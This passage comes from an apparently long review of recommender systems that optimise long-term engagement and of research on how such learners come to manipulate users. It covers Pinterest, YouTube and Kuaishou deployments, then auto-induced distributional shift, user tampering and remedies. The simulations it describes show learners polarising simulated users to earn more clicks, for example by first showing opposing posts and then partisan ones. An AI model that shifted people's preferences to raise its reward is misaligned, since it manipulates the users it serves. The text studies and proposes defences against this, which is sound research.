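Jiang and colleagues note that people who revisit sooner are more active over the following month, but that this may be because active people revisit sooner anyway. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, screened hundreds of possible signals for Pinterest. They studied people who had used the service on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, and the team examined what those people had done the day before the change. Saving Pins and exploring in depth predicted becoming a regular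 user, while skimming many subjects predicted the opposite once the team controlled for how many Pins each person saw.

The team turned the results into "downstream rewards". One is a forecast of what a user will do in the rest of the session after opening a Pin:

later value = Σ γ^(i−1) × value of the i-th later action

Pinterest assigns value to saves, downloads and screenshots, but not to merely opening another Pin. Its engineers call a chain of Pins, each opened from the one before, a "rabbit hole", a phrase EU regulators also use for the harm they see in TikTok's feed.

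This sum is a reinforcement learning return, cut off at the end of the session. The ranker learns to forecast it from logs, and the software adds the forecast to the usual weighted total. No training step searches for a better policy, but sorting by the forecast can still favor a Pin for its effect on later behavior. A recommender trained without reinforcement learning therefore isn't necessarily myopic.

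Another reward penalizes Pins that people open and close almost at once. Its first version, which used a one-second cutoff for everyone, improved the home feed's overall figures. Over a longer period, though, occasional users engaged less and returned less, and the home feed had taken some of its gains from other parts of Pinterest. With a half-second cutoff for occasional users, the reward raised total time by 0.35% without driving them away.

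The reward most relevant to the dispute over preference shift gives double weight to training examples in which a user engages with something unlike all her established interests. Wang and colleagues used it to encourage people to find new uses for Pinterest. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. We can't tell from this result whether the interests were new to those people or only new to Pinterest.

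The reward for deeper sessions raised weekly active users by about 0.1% in tests on the home feed and notifications. Pinterest has deployed downstream rewards in both, and in search and related Pins.

### Correcting for more than one choice

YouTube's REINFORCE system corrected its logs for the choice it was training, but not for the later choices that also contributed to the reward. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, most of whom work for the Russian company VK, tried to correct for those later choices too. They trained a music recommender on a public dataset of five billion interactions, but have not tested it on live users.

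The reward for each song is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the song that the user played. It accumulates over an unbroken run of recommended songs, with a γ of 0.9. For each choice, the correction takes the ratio that YouTube used, the new policy's probability over the old system's, and multiplies it across that song and up to nine more:

weight = p₁/β₁ × p₂/β₂ × … × p₁₀/β₁₀

The researchers capped this product at 0.5. The cap can be this low because they divide by the sum of the weights, so only the weights' relative sizes matter.

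To estimate how the policy would do with real listeners, they combined the reweighted logs with a model that predicts listeners' responses:

| Training | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| Predict the next song | 0.605 |
| Predict the next song the user will like or finish | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE, correcting one choice | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE, correcting up to 10 choices | 0.631 |

The extra correction adds less than 1%, and nothing beyond ten choices. Reinforcement learning gains about 2% over the better form of ordinary prediction. Both gains are small for an estimate that depends on a model of listeners, and the researchers say that such tests can't replace live ones.

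They also tried planning: before choosing a song, the software generated several sequences of up to eight songs, predicted the listener's response to each and played the first song of the most promising one. With enough sequences, a model trained only to predict which songs people would like or finish scored slightly higher than the REINFORCE model. They used the same model of listeners to choose the sequences and to score them, so the scores are probably too high. But planning lets a recommender trained only for immediate responses optimize over a longer horizon without retraining.

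Matveev and colleagues list four reasons why companies find reinforcement learning hard to deploy. Feedback is extremely sparse, with users in their data liking about 1% of songs. The right reward is unclear. Training on a system's own latest choices requires infrastructure that can respond and update quickly. And tests on old logs predict a new policy's effects poorly. Wang and colleagues add that a reward that suits one part of a service, such as search, may not suit another, such as notifications.

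### Systems by reward and horizon

The published systems differ in two ways that the phrase "reinforcement learning" hides: what they reward and how far ahead they count.

| System | Method | Reward or target | How far ahead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | RL | Activity and interactions, minus a penalty per notification | Long-term; several weeks of data for page managers | Replaced older system |
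| YouTube candidate generator | RL | Clicks and watching | 4–10 hours | Live |
| YouTube SlateQ ranker | RL | Engagement | Several visits, up to an unpublished number of days | Three-week live test |
| Kuaishou RLUR | RL | Time until next session, plus engagement | All later sessions, discounted | Fully launched |
| Kuaishou viewer–creator model | RL | Value of a viewer's interactions with a creator | "Lifelong" | Live tests, 20% of users |
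| *RecoMind* | RL | User responses such as watching | One session | Live test |
| Taobao query suggestions | RL | Clicks | Immediate response | Live test |
| VK music model | RL | Likes and listening | One session | Offline only |
| Pinterest downstream rewards | Prediction | Later saves, downloads and others | Mostly one session | Live |
| Pinterest revisits | Prediction | Saving and revisiting a Pin | 7 days | Live |
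| X's For You feed | Prediction | Weighted sum of responses | Immediate response | Live |

Gauci and colleagues explain that an automatic controller at Facebook kept the proportion of notifications sent close to the old system's. The gain in activity therefore probably came from choosing better notifications to send, rather than from sending more.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes the Kuaishou viewer–creator model, which raised weekly retention on the short-video feed by 0.021% in late 2024. The paper says this gain reflects "millions of additional active users", which can't be right because the feed would need nearly five billion users for a 0.021% gain to add even one million.

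*AIGQ* (2026) describes the Taobao system, which suggests searches to shoppers. Engineers update it daily by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on clicks. Seven-day retention rose by 3.73% in a thirty-day test, although the system wasn't trained to increase it. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) studies a recommender whose reward is another model's score, and finds that a higher score doesn't always bring more engagement. Matveev and colleagues make the same point about OneRec, a generative recommender, because its reinforcement learning mostly teaches it to agree with a ranking model.

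X has published the most about a feed that only predicts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X's release of August 13, 2026 included the weights in use. A like counted 0.5, a reply 5, sharing a copied link 20 and a report −234. X added a note explaining that the weights apply to predicted probabilities and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Some readers had concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes.

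Those weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who compares the releases, lists the penalty for "not interested" as 43.2 in August, 47.52 in late September and 52.272 in mid-October. Each increase is exactly 10%, which looks more like a change made by a person, or by a test with preset options, than a value learned by a model. At Kuaishou, by contrast, the policy adjusts such weights at every request.

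The published code leaves some questions about X open. Antipov reports that some settings depend on which experimental group a user is in, so X may still be choosing among versions of its feed by their long-term results. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted a similar gap in the company's 2023 release, which left out the trained models and the data behind them.

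### How common it is, and what companies don't publish

The same article called Twitter's 2023 system a standard engagement predictor, like those on most major platforms. That still seems to be the norm. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning remains difficult to put into production, and Matveev and colleagues described immediate responses such as clicks as the usual target. But YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou, which are among the largest services in the world, have all run long-horizon reinforcement learning on real users. In each case it controlled one part of the service: a source of candidates, some of the notifications, or the weights in a formula. Long-horizon reinforcement learning is therefore probably uncommon among recommenders, but a large share of the people who use recommenders have probably encountered its results.

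Training for return visits is probably more widespread when all methods are counted. Pinterest does it by prediction, and Wang and colleagues mention work at Netflix that aims at long-term satisfaction using a proxy reward and a bandit. Meta's 2026 description of Reels includes a prediction of whether a user will keep watching, which extends slightly beyond the next video. The absence of Spotify and ByteDance from the table is not evidence that they train only for the next click.

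The number of published papers is a poor guide to how much of the industry trains recommenders for return visits. Lin and colleagues selected 98 papers on reinforcement learning for recommendation, but a researcher can publish such a paper without any company using the method. Papers from companies mostly report live tests that worked, so readers rarely learn how many long-horizon policies failed, or whether a company later switched off one that had succeeded. Engineers also gain from presenting a method as new, while a company facing lawsuits over addictive design has reason not to announce that it trains software to bring people back sooner.

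Even detailed papers don't explain how the system gets users to return, which is what a regulator or a parent would most want to know. Cai and colleagues report the discount factor, the inputs and the range of the weights, but not the weights the policy chose. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether RLUR brings infrequent users back by showing them longer videos, by favoring videos that start arguments in the comments, or in some other way.

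## When a learner has a reason to change its own users

Facebook and Kuaishou rewarded their systems for what users did later, so it should be no surprise if those systems affect later behavior. Training a model only to predict the next click may not prevent this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows, using very simple learners, that this safeguard can fail once a second process starts choosing among several copies of the model, even though each copy's training stays the same.

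### Two ways to improve a forecast

A model that predicts clicks can become more accurate because it has learned more about its users, or because its users have become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. If engineers train a crash predictor on summer data and then use it on snowy roads, its input data shift, but the predictor did not cause the shift. A collision alarm that works does cause ADS, because it prevents the crashes it predicts, and that shift is desirable.

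For a recommender, ADS takes two forms. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. Concept shift is a change in what a given user responds to. For example, people who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable the next time. Concept shift includes both preference shift and a user's discovery of music she would always have liked, because her clicks change in both cases.

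Krueger and colleagues also distinguished whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive is present if some behavior would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, if moderates are hard to predict, driving them away would raise a recommender's accuracy, so the incentive is present. A model that learns from one click at a time gets no credit for a change in its audience, so the incentive stays hidden. A process that compares models by their accuracy over several weeks could reveal it. Even then the models might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which stories make moderates leave.

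Russell's reasoning in his paragraph on click-through supports the claim that feeds have an incentive to change users. Freitas-Groff doubted his further conclusion that feeds pursue that incentive. User tampering, in which a reinforcement learner changes people's preferences to earn more reward later, happens only if the learner pursues such an incentive.

### Playing against a past self

To find out which learners reveal such incentives, Krueger and colleagues wrote two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals. The clearer one is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move:

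| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the learner 1/2 more reward now than cooperating, regardless of its previous action, but cooperating adds 1 to its next reward. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, one that always cooperates gets 0, and one that alternates averages −1/4. Cooperating gives the higher discounted return when γ is above 0.5, the same threshold as in the example of items A and B. A myopic learner, with γ = 0, should defect.

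A learner passes by defecting, because the test is whether engineers succeeded in making it myopic. Cooperating represents giving up something now to change the environment, as a feed might give up clicks today to make a user more engaged tomorrow.

Learners trained by REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This outer loop scores each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval, when a learner that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns −1/2. The outer loop therefore keeps copying cooperators, while the training inside each learner pushes toward defection.

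Krueger and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and with large populations the outer loop often led learners to cooperate. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and a shorter interval between rounds of copying gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Some learners failed even when the interval was a single step, so that the outer loop counted rewards no further ahead than the learners did. Suppose five learners all cooperate and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, because it cooperated the step before, and the outer loop copies it over another learner. Two steps later both defectors earn −1/2 while the other three still earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators. Because a learner's present behavior is correlated with its past behavior, the outer loop ends up selecting for cooperation.

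Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, can go wrong in a similar way without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, which it could not observe. Most of its defections therefore followed another defection and gave a reward of −1/2, while most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and gave a reward of 0. This kept its estimates for the two actions nearly equal.

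The Q-learning result is fragile, though. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 failed. These failures also needed a special start, in which the learner had one invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and began as if it had just cooperated. So setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behavior, although without this kind of start the learner always learned to defect.

The other unit test is closer to a click predictor, since it uses supervised learning. The task is to guess two random numbers, each 0 on average, so the best guess is 0 for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one makes the other exactly 0 on the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error but removes the next step's error on the other number. Plain supervised learning passed this test too, and adding population-based training again led to failures.

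As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps it survive. In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of plain learners, although with 10 learners and one-step intervals some still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping failed.

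### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues next built a small model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a neural network, trained only to predict which type of article the user will click, puts one type at the top of the page. Users of the same type as the visitor then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, and their interest in that type of article increases.

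They ran 20 of these recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the audience, and repeated the experiment 20 times with and without population-based training, an outer loop that compared the recommenders every ten steps and copied the more accurate ones. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and the audience and its interests changed faster too. By the end, interests had also changed more. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

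This comes close to what Russell described. The recommenders' incentive to make people more predictable came from the outer loop, which selected for accuracy, and not from supervised training.

The simulation does not show that the effect is large in practice. It builds in drift by making users' interest in whatever the site shows always go up, and a recommender without an outer loop also changed its users. The outer loop made the drift faster and larger, but only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less drift than ordinary training. The pattern also depended on the audience starting out evenly mixed and on its makeup changing faster than people's interests.

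Context swapping had worked in the unit tests, but under population-based training it did not noticeably reduce the drift, and it made the plain recommenders learn more slowly. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the audiences become different from one another, so what a recommender has learned from one audience is wrong for the next. Real audiences also differ, which makes context swapping hard to use in a real service.

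### Learning and steering

Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, studies forecasts that influence what they forecast. It explains why an outer loop can find what ordinary training misses. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a model that predicts someone will like a video. The service then displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it.

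Suppose a service forecasts the share of viewers who will click on a video, and the share who do click is 20% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 20% leads 30% to click. After retraining, the model forecasts 30%, and 35% click. Further retraining moves both numbers toward 40%. A model that forecasts 40% is "performatively stable", meaning that it is the best model for the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the data the model produces give no evidence against it.

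A wrong forecast can have a smaller error than a correct one if it changes what viewers do. The error here is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. If the model forecasts 40% and 40% of viewers click, the error is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it forecast 0%, the service would bury the video, 20% of viewers would click anyway, and the error would be 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The second error is smaller because burying the video makes viewers more alike in whether they click.

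Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model into two parts:

error after launch = error on today's data + change in error because the launch changes the data

They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second part steering. In the example, 40% of today's viewers click, so the forecast of 0% has an error of 0.40 on them and learning would not lead to it. Steering lowers that error by 0.20. Retraining on logs will not find this forecast, because it evaluates every candidate on data that an earlier model produced. A company could find it by launching several forecasts and comparing the results, as population-based training did with the news recommenders.

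How much a company can gain by steering its users depends on how much its choices affect them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this performative power, defined as the largest average change in users that any action open to the company could cause. A company with no performative power has no incentive to steer. In a simple economic model, this power increases with personalization and decreases when users have alternatives.

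The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) considers data that depend on every model so far, as a listener's taste may depend on years of playlists. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds changes in the data that would have happened whatever the model. If a music service's listeners drift toward sad songs, the service can't tell from the drift alone whether its recommendations caused it.

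### Drift without an incentive

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that a myopic recommender can change people even when its incentive to do so is hidden. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with one simulated user in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). Her interest in an item rises a little each time she clicks on it and falls each time she ignores it. They proved that, under mild assumptions, her interest in an item that keeps appearing eventually goes to an extreme. The recommender can only make this happen faster or slower.

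They compared five recommenders, each of which showed five items at a time. One chose at random and two were bandits. A fourth, the "oracle", was given the user's exact current interests and showed her what she liked most. The fifth, a long-horizon recommender, maximized long-run clicks by showing the items whose clicks raised her interest fastest. It drove her interests to extremes fastest, followed by the oracle, then the bandits, and finally the random recommender. The oracle does not plan ahead, so most of what worries critics of feeds could happen without any incentive to change users. The gap between the oracle and the long-horizon recommender is how much such an incentive would add.

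Jiang and colleagues found that better predictions speed up the feedback loop, while steadily adding new items slows it because no item has to be shown repeatedly. Random exploration can make the loop worse, since it may find the items that change the user most. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper from Facebook, analyzes a similar loop for matrix factorization, in which a person who keeps seeing objectionable videos may start to look for them.

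### Are A/B tests an outer loop?

Many companies train models to predict immediate responses, then run A/B tests and keep the versions that raise watch time or retention. This process resembles an outer loop, and if the resemblance is close enough, a service could come to change what its users want even though every model in it predicts only the next click. This is an inference from how companies work. Krueger and colleagues did not study a deployed service, and no experiment described here confirms the inference.

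In the example of items A and B, suppose the current ranker shows newcomers A, and an engineer tests a version that, for some unrelated reason, shows them B. If the test counts clicks over five steps, the new version wins. The company could then launch it without anyone knowing that it won by changing users.

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe their engineering work at YouTube as a two-level optimization. At the lower level, a ranking model learns to maximize a reward built from what users do during a session. At the upper level, YouTube looks for the configuration (including the network's structure and the definition of the reward) whose trained model does best on "north star" metrics of long-term satisfaction. The upper level depends on live tests, which take days or weeks to give feedback. This is the clearest published case of an outer loop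 around a recommender, but it doesn't isolate the effect that Krueger and colleagues found, because the ranking model already uses reinforcement learning and is not myopic.

An outer loop can reward a feed for changing its users only if the test runs long enough for the gains to exceed the losses. In the earlier example, a feed that turned a moderate user into a partisan broke even after 300 posts. If she sees 100 posts a day, that feed would win only in a test longer than three days. If the posts convert only one user in a hundred, the feed breaks even after 102 days, which is about as long as Kuaishou's 100-day test and much longer than the few days for which YouTube ran its REINFORCE experiments.

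Short tests can also reward changes that companies later regret. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, but later they leave. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured how Google's ads change the people who see them. Users become less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones and more likely after seeing good ones. The researchers built a model that predicts these long-term effects from short-term measurements, and Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by half. Their work shows that a company can detect auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) in its own users and choose a product accordingly. In this case, considering long-term effects was better for users because annoying them cost Google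 money.

How a company splits users into test groups also affects whether a recommender benefits from changing them. If a person stays in the same group throughout a test, a version that changes her gets the benefit, as in the simulation, where each recommender kept its own audience. When the company draws new random groups for the next test, people whom the old version changed end up on both sides. This works like context swapping, and it keeps the outer loop from rewarding behavior whose benefits come only after a test ends. Assigning versions by visit instead of by person gives the same protection within a test. Versions that train on a shared log also pass some of their gains to the other versions.

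An A/B test compares two groups, so it can miss a change that both undergo. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners whose recommenders retrained at intervals. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied tastes than those who followed them less, but each person's choices had become less varied over time under every recommender. Some of this decline may come from the simulated people's own habits, since they also chose from their past purchases. An A/B test between two of these recommenders would have measured only the difference between them, so the shared decline would not have affected the result.

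The incentive also depends on the metric. The simulated news site selected for accuracy, so it could gain by losing the users it predicted badly. If a company measures total watch time or daily users, its results get worse when people leave, which removes most of that incentive. The incentive would return if the company averaged engagement over only the users who remained. Measuring watch time does not remove the incentive to change what users like, since a user who becomes keener on the videos watches more.

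The analogy between population-based training and A/B testing is weakest on the strength of selection. Population-based training compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied what they had learned along with their settings. Krueger and colleagues note that this gives it more control than most outer loops have. An A/B test usually compares a few versions over days or weeks, and it mainly preserves a design, which then goes on learning from new data. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes these tests as expensive and slow, with sparse and delayed feedback. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, makes the same inference about chatbots. It estimates that selection provides one bit of information per proposed update, keep or drop, and argues that this probably hasn't shaped chatbots much so far. Engineers also choose which versions to propose for their own reasons, and random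 variation plays a smaller part than it does in a population of learners. But a test with millions of users can detect a difference of a tenth of a percent, which a population of 20 could not.

Companies are now automating the outer loop, which could strengthen it. *CORAL* (2026) describes a language model that continually adjusts the recommenders of two large social platforms and learns from the measured results. The model raised engagement, including among new users. At YouTube, one AI agent proposes changes to the ranking model, and another decides daily which changes to test live and which tests to stop. Several of their changes have gone into production. The first agent can search the logs for patterns, such as a link between sharing a video and watching for longer, and write a new reward based on them.

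Faster proposals mean more versions to choose among, even if each test still takes weeks. YouTube's agents work under limits, such as not letting a certain metric rise by more than 1%. A limit like this can protect what users want only if the company can measure what they want.

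## Simulated recommenders that shift preferences, and proposed remedies

Krueger and colleagues' news recommenders learned only from the next click, so they needed an outer loop to speed up the drift in simulated readers' interests. A learner with a long horizon can do this without an outer loop. Two groups of researchers have trained such learners on simulated users whose tastes can change, and in both cases the learner changed those tastes to get more engagement. Because the researchers designed both simulations to reward this strategy, the results don't show how often it would work on a real service. The simulations do show what such a strategy looks like, and they let researchers test remedies.

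### A path through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) formalized the concept of user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, which they first circulated in 2021.

In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a media platform. Both click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender's state is a record of clicks, so it is the same for both students, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next click therefore depends on the user's hidden preferences, which the state leaves out.

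Kasirzadeh and Evans drew this as a causal influence diagram, a chart of causes and effects that marks a learner's decisions and its rewards. A recommendation can lead to reward along two paths:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → hidden preferences → later clicks → later reward

Engineers want the learner to use the path that runs through clicks but not preferences. The path through preferences gives the learner what Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, call an instrumental control incentive. A learner can have this incentive over anything on a path from its decisions to its reward. The diagram shows only that the incentive is possible, not that the learner would gain by acting on it.

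By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. This is close to the test that reallyeli proposed in the forum debate over Russell's claim. Taken alone, the definition is too broad. In the two-item example, a contextual bandit shows B to people who have already seen it, but would show them A if seeing B did not change anyone's preferences. The bandit therefore meets the definition, although its training never rewards it for changing preferences.

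User tampering resembles reward tampering, in which a learner interferes with the mechanism that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the two as distinct because user tampering changes the user's clicks, which determine the reward, but leaves the scoring rule (one point per click, say) the same. The distinction matters for remedies because several fixes for reward tampering work only if the hidden quantity has no effect on what the learner observes next. Here the hidden quantity is the user's preferences, which affect her clicks, the data the recommender learns from.

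One fix that does carry over, proposed by Everitt and colleagues, is to build a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's preferences. But if a user with little interest in politics became interested on her own, the recommender would still show her very little of it.

### Thirty political posts

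In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. There are five kinds of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
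| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users who see left-wing posts likewise become more likely to click on right-wing posts. Nothing else changes users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research which found that seeing opposing views on social media can polarize people, and describe their version as greatly simplified.

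The recommender used Q-learning, with a reward of 1 for each click and a γ of 0.999. Its state held only the number of posts it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked, so it had to infer the user's type from these counts. It learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists centrist posts, since it could not change these users' preferences. The three stages also appeared with types of user it had not met in training.

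An example with invented numbers shows why the second stage increases total clicks. A strong-left user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts but only 10% of right-wing posts, so showing her a right-wing post loses the recommender 0.3 clicks on average. Suppose seeing that post raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 44%. The recommender then makes up the loss after eight more left-wing posts. Showing her the right-wing post therefore increases total clicks early in a session of 30 posts but not near the end, when the recommender had stopped doing it.

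Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best. It got about as much reward as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy when a safer one was almost as good. The result also suggests that tampering added little reward even in a simulation designed for it, and a small advantage would be harder to learn from the noisy data of a real service. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the rule's first ten posts come from the opposing side, so it also polarizes people a little by accident.

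The simulated users also never leave, however many unwelcome posts they get. Real users would, and a recommender that drove them away would lose their later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best possible policy, whereas a deep network might have settled on a good policy that didn't tamper. Their result shows that tampering is part of the best policy in this small simulation, but not that a deep Q-network like the one Facebook used for notifications would learn to tamper.

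### Forecasting how users will change

A company would want to know how a recommender might shift users' preferences before launching it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tried to predict these shifts from the logs companies already have.

The logs record what people saw and what they chose, but not what they wanted. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to guess each user's current preferences from her history, and used a fixed formula to turn the guess into a prediction of her next choice:

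chance of choosing an item ∝ its share of the feed × e^(β × match with her preferences)

Here β measures how consistently people choose what suits them. Learning to predict these choices improves the network's estimate of the user's preferences. Once trained, the network can predict future interactions by repeatedly taking a feed from the new recommender, simulating a choice and updating its estimate.

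The researchers simulated users so that they could check the guesses against known preferences. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item suits a user best when the two point the same way. Users' preferences start at around 130° and slowly shift toward whatever would make them enjoy the feed they expect to get, a rule adapted from economics. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are around 80° than at nearby angles, and most consistently around 270°. Consistent users yield more engagement, so Russell's claim that predictable users are worth more is one of the simulation's assumptions.

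The simulated users' preferences drifted toward 80° when a recommender showed them items at random. Carroll and colleagues call this drift "natural preference shifts" and use it to approximate what would happen with no recommender. An RL recommender with a γ of 0.99 moved preferences to the other side of the circle, where they gathered around 270°. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way but less strongly.

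Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender three times. They asked how well its items suited the user at the time she chose them, how well they would have suited her initial preferences, and how well they would have suited the preferences she would have had under the random recommender. They also trained versions with a penalty, which means in practice that all three scores counted equally toward the reward:

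| Engagement as judged by | Myopic | RL | Myopic, penalized | RL, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, RL gets 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender but has the lowest sum, because it serves items that the original users would have disliked. Penalized RL has the highest sum, which mainly shows that training worked, since it was rewarded for the sum. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the myopic recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company would probably see it differently, since Kuaishou launched its retention system for a gain of less than half a percent in how often people opened the app.

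The forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but were not accurate enough to measure their sums. When the researchers trained RL on the learned model of users instead of on the simulated users, the model's estimate of the unpenalized version's sum was 7.17, but the true sum was 3.36. For the penalized version, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model was least accurate for the recommender that shifted users most, which is the one a company would most need to detect.

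Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which RL would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. A notice from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, omitted this caveat. It announced that the study had "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", and didn't mention that the users were simulated.

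### Removing the incentive

A penalty gives a recommender an incentive to keep users' preferences close to a chosen path. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead tried to give the learner no incentive to shift preferences in any direction.

Farquhar and colleagues explain the idea with a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary learner pushes him. They instead score each action as if the person would stay where he is, whatever the robot does. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the robot detects this and takes the short way.

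In a recommender, the user's preferences play the role of the person on the path. Training scores each recommendation as if her preferences would develop the way they do under some default, such as random recommendations. In the two-item example, suppose a newcomer would not come to like B by default. The learner then scores B at 0.3 of a click at every future step and shows her A. But if a friend gets her interested in B, the learner shows her B.

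Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They protected readers' interests but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. They tried three defaults: interests that never change, interests under random recommendations, and interests in which each reader's favorite topic gains a little at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

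None of the approaches tested stopped the simulated readers' interests from drifting, because these readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, since an accurate recommender keeps showing the same topic. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger.

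Removing an incentive therefore protects people only if the influence that remains is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut when fumbled with or used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from competing sides. But they say their method would fail if the content that best fits someone's current views happened to radicalize him.

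The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Someone has to draw the causal diagram, decide which parts of a person are off limits and find a way to observe them. Even then, engineers generally can't measure the effects the method needs from experiments alone if those effects unfold over more than one step, so they would have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions.

### Shorter horizons and limits on influence

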